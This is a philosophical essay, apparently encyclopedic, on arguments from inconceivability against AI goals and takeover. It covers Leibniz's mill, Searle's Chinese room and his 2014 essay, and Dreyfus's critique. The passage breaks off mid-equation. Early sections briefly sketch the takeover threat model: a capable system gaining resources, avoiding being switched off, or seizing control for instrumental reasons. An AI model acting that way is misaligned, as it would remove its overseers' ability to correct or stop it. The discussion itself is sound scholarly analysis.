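# Arguments from inconceivability against AI goals, agency and takeover

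## What an argument from inconceivability is

An argument from inconceivability concludes that something is impossible, or very unlikely, because one cannot conceive how it could be true. Philosophers have argued this way about matter and the mind for centuries. Some sceptics about artificial intelligence (AI) do the same. They find it inconceivable that a computer program could understand anything, want anything or try to dominate anyone, and they infer that AI cannot threaten human control. The event they rule out is usually called takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot regain it.

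People fear takeover because developers are building AI systems that plan and act towards an outcome with little supervision, and a system can reach almost any outcome more easily if it has resources and nobody can switch it off. If such a system became more capable than its overseers and pursued an outcome they had not intended, they might be unable to stop it.

A sceptic might say, "I can't see how a program could ever want anything, so there is nothing to be afraid of." The full argument has four steps.

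1. I cannot conceive how a program could want anything.
2. Whatever I cannot conceive is impossible.
3. Takeover requires a program that wants something.
4. So there is no danger of takeover.

The spoken sentence leaves out steps 2 and 3. A critic can attack step 1, 2 or 3 without disputing the others.

Step 1 is a report about one person. Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, describes a common worry about such reports. Conceiving of a thing is enough to show that it is conceivable, but failing to conceive of it does not show that it is inconceivable, since someone less tired or more able might have succeeded.

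Step 2 is a general principle that links what people can conceive of to what can exist, and it isn't specific to computers. A critic can accept that nobody has any idea how a program could want things and still deny that this settles whether one could.

Step 3 is a claim about danger, and one can reject it while accepting everything the sceptic believes about machine minds. A chess program presumably has no desires, but it still wins games. It has what can be called a functional goal, meaning an outcome that a system reliably steers towards across changing circumstances, whether or not it feels or understands anything. If functional goals are enough for takeover, step 3 is false. Even if all three premises hold, step 4 covers only takeover, and a person can still do great harm with a program that has no desires.

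### Failing to conceive, finding a contradiction, and being unable to settle it

"I can't conceive it" may describe several different states of mind, and they differ a good deal in what they are worth as evidence.

Someone fails to conceive of a claim being true when they try to picture or describe a situation in which it is true and cannot. Descartes observed that nobody can form a mental image of a thousand-sided polygon clear enough to tell it from other many-sided figures, yet anyone can think about one. Steffensen therefore counts both mental images and purely conceptual thought as conceiving. Someone who cannot picture a machine with desires may still be able to conceive of one through conceptual thought.

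Finding a contradiction means seeing that a claim conflicts with itself or with something known. A circular thousand-sided polygon conflicts with itself. Water without hydrogen conflicts with something known, though a person who hasn't learned what water is made of can suppose that it exists. A contradiction is stronger than a failure to conceive because other people can check it, however good or bad their imaginations are. Many philosophers accept that whatever is contradictory is impossible. Steffensen suspects that they sometimes slide from there to the much more doubtful view that whatever is inconceivable is impossible, either because they treat "contradictory" and "inconceivable" as synonyms or because they began to look for a contradiction after failing to conceive the thing. A sceptic who really has found a contradiction in the idea of a program that wants something can drop step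 2. He is offering a proof, so his critics have to find a false premise in it and can't answer him by telling him to try harder to imagine such a program.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), adds a further case, that of claims which are neither conceivable nor inconceivable. He counts a claim as conceivable for someone if she can imagine a situation that she takes to make it true, and as inconceivable for her if she takes every situation she can imagine to make it false. His example of a claim that is neither is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted when he wrote. One can imagine a mathematician announcing an exception, but the announcement might be mistaken, so the imagined scene does not make the conjecture false. Imagining a century of failed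 searches for an exception does not make it true either. Someone who can imagine only situations like these has no basis for drawing a conclusion about possibility from them.

This case matters for the sceptic because of the word "how" in step 1. We can conceive, and even know, that something happens without being able to conceive how it does. People knew that swallows came back each spring long before anyone could say how the birds found their way. A sceptic who cannot see how a program would come to want things may therefore be in the same position as Yablo's reader with Goldbach's conjecture, which is well short of finding it inconceivable in Yablo's sense.

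### The two theses and their counterparts

Step 2 has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, the entailment thesis, is that whatever is inconceivable is impossible. The weak version, the evidence thesis, is that inconceivability is fallible evidence of impossibility. Steffensen sets out both theses and their counterparts, which link conceivability to possibility in the same two ways.

| | From inconceivable to impossible | From conceivable to possible |
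|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If P is inconceivable, P is impossible | If P is conceivable, P is possible |
| Evidence | That P is inconceivable is evidence that P is impossible | That P is conceivable is evidence that P is possible |

The inference from conceivability to possibility has had far more attention than the inference from inconceivability to impossibility. According to Menzies, in *Possibility and Conceivability*, Descartes, Berkeley and Hume all took conceivability as the mark of the possible, and more recent philosophers have largely abandoned that tradition. The two inferences are easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. Someone can hold that everything conceivable is possible without taking a view on whether inconceivable things are possible.

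The entailment thesis amounts to the claim that everything possible is conceivable, which is hard to believe because human imagination would have to reach every possibility. A single exception refutes it, and exceptions seem easy to find. Steffensen mentions a football fan who cannot conceive of Barcelona losing a match. Defenders can explain some exceptions away. One philosopher reported that he could not imagine parallel lines meeting, although they can meet. Defenders reply that he had tacitly confined himself to Euclid's geometry, where they cannot. Similarly, the fan may just be unwilling to try. But it would be very optimistic to expect that every exception can be explained in this way.

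The evidence thesis can hold even if it has many exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that someone considers 200 claims, half of them possible and half impossible, and manages to conceive 60 of the possible ones and none of the impossible ones. Of the 140 claims she cannot conceive, 100, or about 71 per cent, are impossible. So although she fails to conceive 40 of the 100 possible claims, each failure raises the chance that the claim is impossible from 50 per cent to about 71. The result depends on both her skill and the share of claims that are impossible to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 claims were impossible, and she still conceived 60 per cent of the possible ones, a failure would raise the chance from 10 per cent to about 22, and most of the claims she could not conceive would be possible.

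So the sceptic must choose between the entailment thesis and the evidence thesis at step 2. The entailment thesis would let him conclude that there is no danger, but it is very probably false. If he relies on the evidence thesis, which is believable, he can conclude at most that takeover is less likely than he would otherwise have thought. How much less likely depends on how reliable people's failures to conceive of something are as evidence about machines and minds, which needs separate testing.

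A sceptic who can't imagine takeover also has to account for the people who find it easy to imagine. Murphy argues in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* that, with suitable qualifications, if inconceivability is a reliable guide to impossibility, then conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility, but the reverse does not hold. That would be a problem for a sceptic who relies on his own inability to imagine takeover but ignores the people who can. Steffensen doubts the argument because it relies on there being more possible propositions than impossible ones, and there seem to be infinitely many of both.

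The sceptic has one real advantage, which comes from how the different kinds of possibility are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) gives the standard picture as three nested ovals. The outermost contains whatever logic alone allows. The middle one contains the metaphysical possibilities, which the natures of things also allow, and the innermost contains the physical possibilities, which the laws of nature allow as well. Philosophers who discuss conceivability mostly have metaphysical possibility in mind, whereas anyone worried about AI wants to know what is physically possible. If a program that wants things were metaphysically impossible, it would be physically impossible too, and no engineer could build it. Inferences from conceivability are less straightforward, because a takeover that someone can conceive might be metaphysically possible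 and still break the laws of nature, or might not be metaphysically possible at all. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, cautions that conceiving of X without Y mainly shows that a person has separate concepts of X and Y. For example, someone can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though water contains hydrogen.

### Leibniz's mill

The classic argument of this type is in Leibniz's *Monadology*, an essay on metaphysics that he began in 1714. Leibniz claims that nobody can explain perception "in terms of figures and motions". He asks the reader to imagine a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning one without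 parts, and never to a machine.

Leibniz uses "perception" to mean a passing state in which a single thing represents many things. He distinguishes it from consciousness, since he believes there are perceptions that nobody is aware of. He uses "appetition", which is something like desire, to mean the inner activity that carries a thing from one perception to the next. He holds that only simple substances have perception or appetition, so if his argument works, it rules out machines that want things as well as machines that perceive.

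What the visitor to Leibniz's machine has learned is less clear than it seems. He sees wheels pushing one another, but this doesn't contradict the machine's perceiving in the way that being circular contradicts having a thousand sides. Leibniz can derive a contradiction by adding his own doctrine that only a thing without parts can perceive, since a machine has parts, but that argument doesn't depend on anything the visitor saw.

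The visitor also doesn't seem to find a perceiving machine inconceivable in Yablo's sense, which would require him to take every machine he can imagine to be one that does not perceive. The story begins by supposing that the machine perceives, and although he doesn't find an explanation of its perception on his tour, he sees nothing that counts against the supposition. Based on the tour alone, he is in the undecided position, because the scene inside the mill makes it neither true nor false that the machine perceives.

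A defender of Leibniz can reasonably reply that the visitor has seen all the parts and their motions, so if mechanism were enough for perception, he has seen everything needed to explain it. This assumes that a person who inspects the parts will recognise what they amount to together, and often people don't. Steffensen, making a different point, gives the example of a financial crash. One can picture brokers throwing paper into the air, but no such picture makes the scene a crash, and the thinker has to supply that in concepts. Similarly, a visitor to a stock exchange would see people, screens and telephones, and might miss the crash. The comparison is limited, however, because with a full record of the trades and an economics textbook, that visitor could work out that a crash was under way. Many people think that no description of wheels, however complete, would let anyone work out in the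 same way that a machine perceives, and the central disagreement over the mill is whether they are right. Those who side with Leibniz believe that the visitor lacks an explanation because none exists, while their opponents say that he lacks the right concepts or has looked at the wrong scale.

Scholars disagree about how Leibniz meant the argument to work. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some think it starts from inexplicability and others from the unity of the subject. Paul Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, surveys three earlier interpretations, partly defends one, and holds that some of Leibniz's other writings on the mill call for a fourth. What a critic has to answer depends on the interpretation. If the argument starts from inexplicability, it needs a version of step 2 to get from "nobody could explain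 this" to "this is not there". If it starts from unity, Leibniz is claiming to prove his conclusion, and the critic should ask why a thing made of parts could not have the required unity.

Leibniz's mill argument applies to present-day AI with hardly any changes. Anyone who opens up a language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, finds a very large collection of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. Many people then feel, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, that they have seen all there is to the machine, and that it plainly cannot understand or want anything.

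### Understanding, wanting and seeking to dominate

Sceptics about AI put different things in the place that wanting occupied in step 1, and the argument changes with each.

Some say that a program could never understand anything. The best known of them is the philosopher John Searle, for his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. When the argument is about understanding, step 3 becomes the claim that a system must understand the world, in Searle's sense, before it can take control of it.

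Others, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, focus on wanting, which they connect with needs and with being alive. One can accept either this claim or the one about understanding and reject the other. For example, a machine might understand what a power station is and not care whether it runs. Step 3 seems more plausible when the argument is about wanting, since it is natural to think that nobody takes over anything without wanting to. The obvious question is whether a functional goal would be enough without wanting.

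Seeking domination is narrower still. The computer scientist Yann LeCun can accept that machines will be intelligent and have goals, and still hold that a drive to dominate is not part of intelligence. Step 3 is weakest here, because a system might have an instrumental reason to gain control, meaning that control would help it achieve some other goal. A system that doesn't value power for its own sake could still seize it if power were useful for some mundane task.

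The sceptics also differ in the kind of argument they think they are making. Searle presents his as a proof, while LeCun's is largely a claim about where the drive to dominate comes from in animals and people. Neither would agree that he is just reporting the limits of his imagination. A critic who calls either man's case an argument from inconceivability therefore has to find the premise that rests only on someone's failure to conceive the alternative.

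## Searle: a program has no understanding and no motives

John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at Berkeley, published the Chinese room argument in 1980 and restated it as a formal proof in 1990. In 2014 he drew on the same ideas to dismiss the fear that superintelligent computers might turn on people.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program also explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

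Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took this to mean that the program understood the story. To test this claim, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself.

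1. He is in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside hand in three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions.
3. He has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another and for handing some back. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. The people outside call the rules the program, and they call what he hands back the answers.
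4. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, and his answers in the two languages look equally good to them. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding. He has everything a program could give a computer, and he understands nothing, so Schank's computer doesn't understand the stories by running the program either. He is more careful about strong AI's other claim, that people understand stories by running a program of this kind. He sees no reason to believe it, but he grants that he hasn't disproved it.

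The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows from these premises that strong AI is false.

So far Searle is arguing from what is conceivable to what is possible, not from inconceivability. He describes a situation in which the program runs without any understanding, and infers that this could happen. A single possible case is enough to refute the claim that a program guarantees understanding. His report that he doesn't understand Chinese is also hard to doubt, since most people know what it is like to look at a page in a script they can't read. The difficult step is from "the man doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing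 in the room does".

### Syntax and semantics

Ten years later, Searle (1990) put the argument into formal steps in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* He called the first three steps axioms.

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols by shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. A thought about an election is about the election.
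3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third axiom. The man in the room has all the syntax, but the symbols mean nothing to him. But Searle also says that the axiom is, at one level, true by definition. He considers it a logical truth because, he says, anyone who tries to imagine the opposite runs into inconsistencies.

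Searle tries to show where the inconsistency lies by supposing that some Chinese thinking really is going on in the symbol-shuffling. The man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking in through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Searle argues that nothing in the symbols favours any of these meanings over the others.

If Searle is right, the shapes and rules alone don't settle what the symbols mean, but this isn't yet a contradiction. It would be hard to read a long conversation in Chinese as a series of legal chess moves without inventing a new code for every exchange, so the Chinese reading may be better than the alternatives. And even if the formal rules leave the meaning open, something else about a running computer might settle it, such as its connections to the things it is used to talk about. Searle can correctly reply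 that those connections aren't part of the program, but then his conclusion covers only the program, not the running computer. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that future research, not logic, would have to settle whether his axiom is true, and they illustrated this with a story about a dark room and a magnet.

Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and that it can't get them just by running a program. He compares this to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. The comparison doesn't specify how the electric engine works.

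Searle believed that machines can think, though people often credit him with the opposite view. He denied only that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program. Brains, in his view, are machines that think. He said that an artificial machine with neurons enough like ours could think too, and that whether some other chemistry would work is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. In 1990 he allowed that, for all anyone knew, a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He also granted that digital computers can think, in the trivial sense that a brain is a digital computer under some description. Some critics predicted that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle didn't object to the prediction, but he said it changed the subject from programs to machines.

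### The systems reply

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but think the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. These critics compare the man to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

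But a part of a man may be able to do things that he can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block suggest that the man who memorises the program would be like someone with a second person in his head. Searle foresaw a version of this idea and replied that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. The critics deny this claim about the part that handles Chinese.

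Searle also ridicules the idea that a person plus some bits of paper understands Chinese, saying he finds it hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could believe it. This objection rests only on his failure to conceive of it. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. A critic can answer this argument from absurd consequences by finding a difference between a stomach and a system that holds a conversation, though Searle insists that the difference lies only in how outsiders interpret the two.

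The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the phrase "bits of paper" in a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. He thought it made the system sound trivial, and suggested imagining a person with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle replied that size didn't matter. He accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, and said his objection had always been that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. In 1990 he claimed to reject the systems reply on "purely logical grounds".

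This is Searle's best answer. It relies on the third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning, rather than on finding anything absurd. But the argument is circular. The Chinese room was meant to support that axiom, and it can do so only if nothing in the room understands Chinese, which Searle now needs the axiom to show. Someone who already believes that the system understands has no reason to accept either step. To avoid the circularity, Searle has to rely on something other than the man's ignorance of Chinese, such as his claim that the same symbols could equally well be about chess.

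### Robots and simulated brains

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or heard people talk about them. Defenders of the robot reply therefore propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for.

Searle first points out that the robot reply gives up strong AI by adding something to the program, which is correct on his definition of strong AI. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world. Another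 kind might work. Searle's answer again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the robot doesn't, and it doesn't establish a contradiction in the idea of a robot that understands.

Defenders of the brain-simulator reply propose a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If the speaker understands, they argue, so must a machine that goes through the same sequence. Searle replaces the computer with a man operating a set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, the man turns valves on and off as his instructions direct, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he calls it absurd to think the two together might.

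The man's ignorance proves little here, since he is only turning taps. According to the encyclopedia entry, readers now have to rely on a "Leibnizian intuition" that waterworks don't understand. This is Leibniz's mill argument with waterworks in place of the mill, and of Searle's three answers it comes closest to an argument from inconceivability.

Searle also argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the nerve firings but leaves out the causal powers by which neurons produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The strength of this argument depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a person adding two numbers seems to get a real sum. Searle later denied that the computer really adds, on grounds that he also used against the fear of superintelligence.

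### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units loosely inspired by the brain. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, and nobody writes a rule book. Searle considered neural networks in 1990, when their results were still modest, and thought that his argument covered them. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network, and saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what Chinese words mean. He also noted that an ordinary step-by-step computer can compute anything that a parallel network can. The man in the room could therefore work through a language model's calculations by hand, although a single sentence would take him many lifetimes. So if the argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a language model.

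One criticism of Searle's argument, the virtual mind reply, seems to fit language models especially well. It holds that a running program can create an agent distinct from both the hardware and the system as a whole, as a video game creates characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised since Searle's death in 2025, lists generative AI systems such as ChatGPT alongside video game characters as familiar models of virtual agents.

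Cole's version of the reply begins with questions that Searle left out. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, because his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. One program might answer in Chinese and in Korean as if it were two people with different memories, each denying that they know the other's language. If anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, so the fact that he doesn't understand them is no evidence that nobody does.

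Virtual minds are a natural comparison for language models, because one model can write as many different characters. The idea gives critics a good answer to Searle's inference that the room doesn't understand because the man inside doesn't. By the same reasoning, one can't conclude that a language model lacks understanding just because its processor does. But this doesn't show that the model understands anything. A game character can seem clever because of its script, and Searle would add that the only evidence for the extra mind is behaviour, which he had already refused to count as proof. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defends Searle, rejects the idea of virtual minds altogether. The dispute about language models is therefore still about whether handling symbols can ever amount to meaning something by them.

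### Intrinsic intentionality

Searle's argument applies to motives as well as understanding. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way mental states are about something, and Searle counts desires and intentions among the states that have it. If a program by itself gives a machine no intentionality, it gives the machine no desires.

We say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. Searle regarded this as harmless metaphor. We describe tools in terms of the purposes they serve for us, but in his view a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of its programmers and users. A mental state with intrinsic intentionality, by contrast, is about something regardless of how an observer interprets it. Searle thought a science of the mind needs this distinction to be a matter of fact, since otherwise anyone could treat people as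 mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

Searle didn't argue for all of this. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied, explicitly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Dennett rejected that starting point. In their 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle described him as holding that nothing has intrinsic intentionality, and that when we credit someone with beliefs we are taking a certain "stance" towards them and their behaviour. If that is right, people don't have a special kind of intentionality that computers lack. The Chinese room can't settle this disagreement, because both men can agree about everything that happens in the room.

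Searle later made a more radical argument, which Preston sets out in a conference paper. Searle had originally granted that a computer handles symbols, but he now argued that it does so only relative to an observer who treats its states as symbols. Computation is defined in terms of syntax, and nothing in physics makes a state of a machine a symbol. He concluded that computation is observer-relative, whereas mental content is intrinsic, so computation can never be sufficient for mental content.

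### The 2014 essay

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published *What Your Computer Can't Know*, Searle's review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. Bostrom's book warns of machines more intelligent than we are, and Floridi's is about how information technology is changing our picture of reality and of ourselves. Searle's answer to both depends on the difference between things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks and things that exist only relative to observers.

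Searle had drawn a similar distinction with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people have the institution of money, whereas what he called brute facts need no human institutions (quoted in Quillette, 2025). In the essay, according to the summary in COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he describes a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4. He argues that the output is insignificant without a person to interpret it, so the computer can't really compute anything alone, while human consciousness needs no interpreter.

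Floridi objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had left out things that depend on a relation. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Floridi thought that the information in a train timetable depends in a similar way on both the message and its receiver. In his reply, Searle repeated that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges derives from conscious minds. Floridi's objection has some force, because it suggests that a state inside a machine might carry information for another part of the machine without anyone observing it. But Floridi also called digital systems no cleverer than a toaster, and agreed with Searle that they can't think or know.

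Searle concludes, against Bostrom, that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. He means it literally when he writes that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes these passages and the reasoning behind them. Searle grants that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess, where it doesn't matter whether the computer is conscious. But he takes the fear of superintelligence to be a fear of malice, and says that anyone who fears malice should care whether it is real. He thinks a computer without consciousness can't have real malice.

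Because of the words "all by themselves", the claim doesn't cover machines that people direct at other people. Searle's argument also doesn't limit what a computer can do. He had told Dennett in 1982 that a robot run by a system of beer cans could in principle simulate human behaviour exactly and still have no mental states. Hibbard objects that the danger comes from a machine's behaviour, whether or not it has mental states.

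Even as an argument about motives, the essay goes beyond the Chinese room. It makes consciousness a condition of having a real motive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support Searle's later shift from understanding to consciousness. The entry mentions the possibility of a robot with the consciousness and desires of a dog but no understanding of language, which a thought experiment about failing to understand Chinese doesn't rule out.

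The essay also moves from a claim about programs to a claim about computers. The earlier argument could show at most that a computer doesn't get a mind just from its program. It might still get one from its hardware. In 1990 Searle wrote that computers give off heat and make humming noises, and that there is no logically compelling reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness. He thought the idea "out of the question" scientifically, but said the Chinese room was not supposed to refute it. His flat denial in 2014 that these machines have any motivation therefore needs the empirical premise that ordinary computer hardware lacks whatever powers of the brain produce a mind. Many people would find that premise plausible. But Searle also wrote in 1990 that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states, and while that is true, it is hard to be confident about which other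 things can't produce them.

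## Dreyfus: human skill cannot be written down as rules

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, expected digital computers to fail at things most children can do, such as following a conversation or recognising a face. He believed that people do these things without following rules, and that a programmer can give a computer only rules. Searle, by contrast, thought that a computer might match human behaviour exactly and still understand nothing.

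Dreyfus's view gives a sceptic a more plausible step 3 than Searle's does, though Dreyfus wasn't writing about takeover. A machine might take control of human affairs without understanding anything in Searle's sense. It is much harder to see how it could do so without coping with situations nobody had described to it in advance. If Dreyfus was right that computers can't cope with such situations, they probably can't take over either. Unlike Searle's thesis, Dreyfus's can be tested, and sixty years of results now bear on it.

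### The 1965 paper

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared such forecasts with the results up to then in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought most of these fields had early success and then stalled. For example, five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated language is.

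Dreyfus explained the stall by contrasting what people do with what the programs did. In a transcript Simon had published, a chess player thinking aloud notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then starts working through moves and replies. Dreyfus called working through moves and replies "counting out", and agreed that computers could do it. But he saw no evidence that the player had found the rook by checking the pieces one at a time. He thought the player had "zeroed in" on it, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board. Dreyfus asked why the player, if he had been counting out thousands of moves unconsciously, would switch to a slow, conscious version of the same method just when he reached the interesting part.

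### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus argued that researchers stayed confident despite these difficulties because of a single belief, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) distinguished four assumptions, which he called biological, psychological, epistemological and ontological.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. Dreyfus had already answered this by citing the neurophysiologist Theodore Bullock, who found that the junctions between neurons add up incoming signals in a graded way, more like an analogue device. This removes one reason for optimism about computers but gives little reason for pessimism, since a digital computer can represent graded quantities as precisely as anyone needs.

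The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is like physically. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had tested this by comparing their program, the General Problem Solver, with a person solving the same logic problem aloud. The person did things that the program didn't, such as going back to correct an earlier step. Newell and Simon noted five discrepancies but still concluded that definite laws of this kind explain such behaviour. Dreyfus replied that Galileo would hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. Supposing that the person carried out the program's steps unconsciously would take for granted what the experiment was meant to show.

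Someone who gives up the psychological assumption can still hold the epistemological one, that rules could reproduce intelligent behaviour even if people don't follow them. The best argument for it is that the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can solve the equations that express those laws, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Dreyfus accepted this, but he pointed out that the equations would describe the brain's chemistry, so they give no reason to expect that anyone can find rules for playing chess or ordering a meal. Nobody knew the equations for the brain, and he thought that solving them would take far too long.

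The ontological assumption is that everything a person needs to know about the world to act intelligently consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense independently of the others. Dreyfus objected that people don't experience the world this way. Someone who walks into a kitchen sees a fridge, without first seeing a white box of a certain height and working out what it is. In the 1972 book he wrote that a person experiences objects as "already interrelated and full of meaning". We can break a situation down into separate facts, but it doesn't follow that we began with them, or that a machine could put the situation back together from them.

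### The regress of relevance

If a computer does have to start from separate facts, it needs some way of choosing the ones that matter. Suppose Maria tells a household robot, "My brother's coming to dinner tonight. Could you get something in?" It matters when the shops close and that her brother can't eat nuts, but not what colour his coat is. A programmer could write a rule telling the robot to consider only opening hours, the number of guests and their diets. But tonight the oven is broken, so a frozen pie is no use, and the programmer has to add a rule about kitchen equipment. If the brother comes again next week after having a tooth out, the programmer has to add another rule about soft food.

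The programmer might try a more general rule, such as "consider anything unusual that affects the meal". The robot would then need a way to tell that a missing tooth affects the meal and a new haircut doesn't, which is the problem the programmer started with. A rule for telling these apart would need another rule for how to apply it, and so on without end.

Dreyfus made a similar point about betting on horses. A machine that considered only age, jockey and past performance might do better than the average handicapper. But the race might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether its jockey has just had a fight with the owner. The machine would never finish if it checked every possibly relevant fact, and it would sometimes miss the decisive one if it ignored most of them. It also couldn't choose extra facts at random, because someone would first have to give it a list of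 all the possibilities.

Dreyfus found the regress in Newell and Simon's work too. One of their programs solved logic problems by planning, which required it to separate important operations from trivial ones. Its designers had sorted the twelve operations themselves, calling eight "essential" and four "inessential". He argued that a program that did the sorting would need another program to plan that task, and that the regress would stop only when a human stepped in.

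Dreyfus thought the regress stops in people because we never start with a neutral list of facts. Our needs make some things matter to us before we have thought about them. These needs are often vague. Someone feels restless, tries a few things, and finds out what was wrong when a walk makes the restlessness go away. Dreyfus concluded that a programmer can't simply write down a person's goals at the start, because the person may discover them only while acting. Some philosophers also hold that wanting anything at all depends on having needs, but Dreyfus uses needs here to explain how people pick out what is relevant.

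Dreyfus thought that intelligence also depended on the body, which he said philosophers from Plato to Descartes had treated as an obstacle to reason. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that our bodies let us deal with our surroundings skilfully without first analysing them. We also learn skills by growing up among other people. Maria's neighbour would know roughly what to serve a guest because he has eaten hundreds of dinners with other people, though he could probably state only a few of the rules.

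This is a believable account of how people avoid the regress. The regress shows that no one can choose relevant facts by consulting a rule at every stage, so at some point a person or machine must respond to what matters without one. Bodies, needs and upbringing produce such responses in us, but Dreyfus would also have to show that nothing else could produce them in a machine.

### The charge of the "Unthinkable Fallacy"

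Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, thought Dreyfus was mostly reporting his own ignorance of programming. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of the "Unthinkable Fallacy", concluding that no procedure for a task exists because one can't think of any. This is an argument from inconceivability, and Dreyfus's wording sometimes invited the charge. In 1967 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" how a computer could use a vague expectation of a whole to work out its parts.

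One of Papert's examples concerned the meaning of words. Dreyfus had argued that each word's meaning depends on its context, and the context depends on the words. A computer would therefore have to settle every word before it could settle any, and would go round in a circle. Papert compared this to solving two equations:

x + y = 101  
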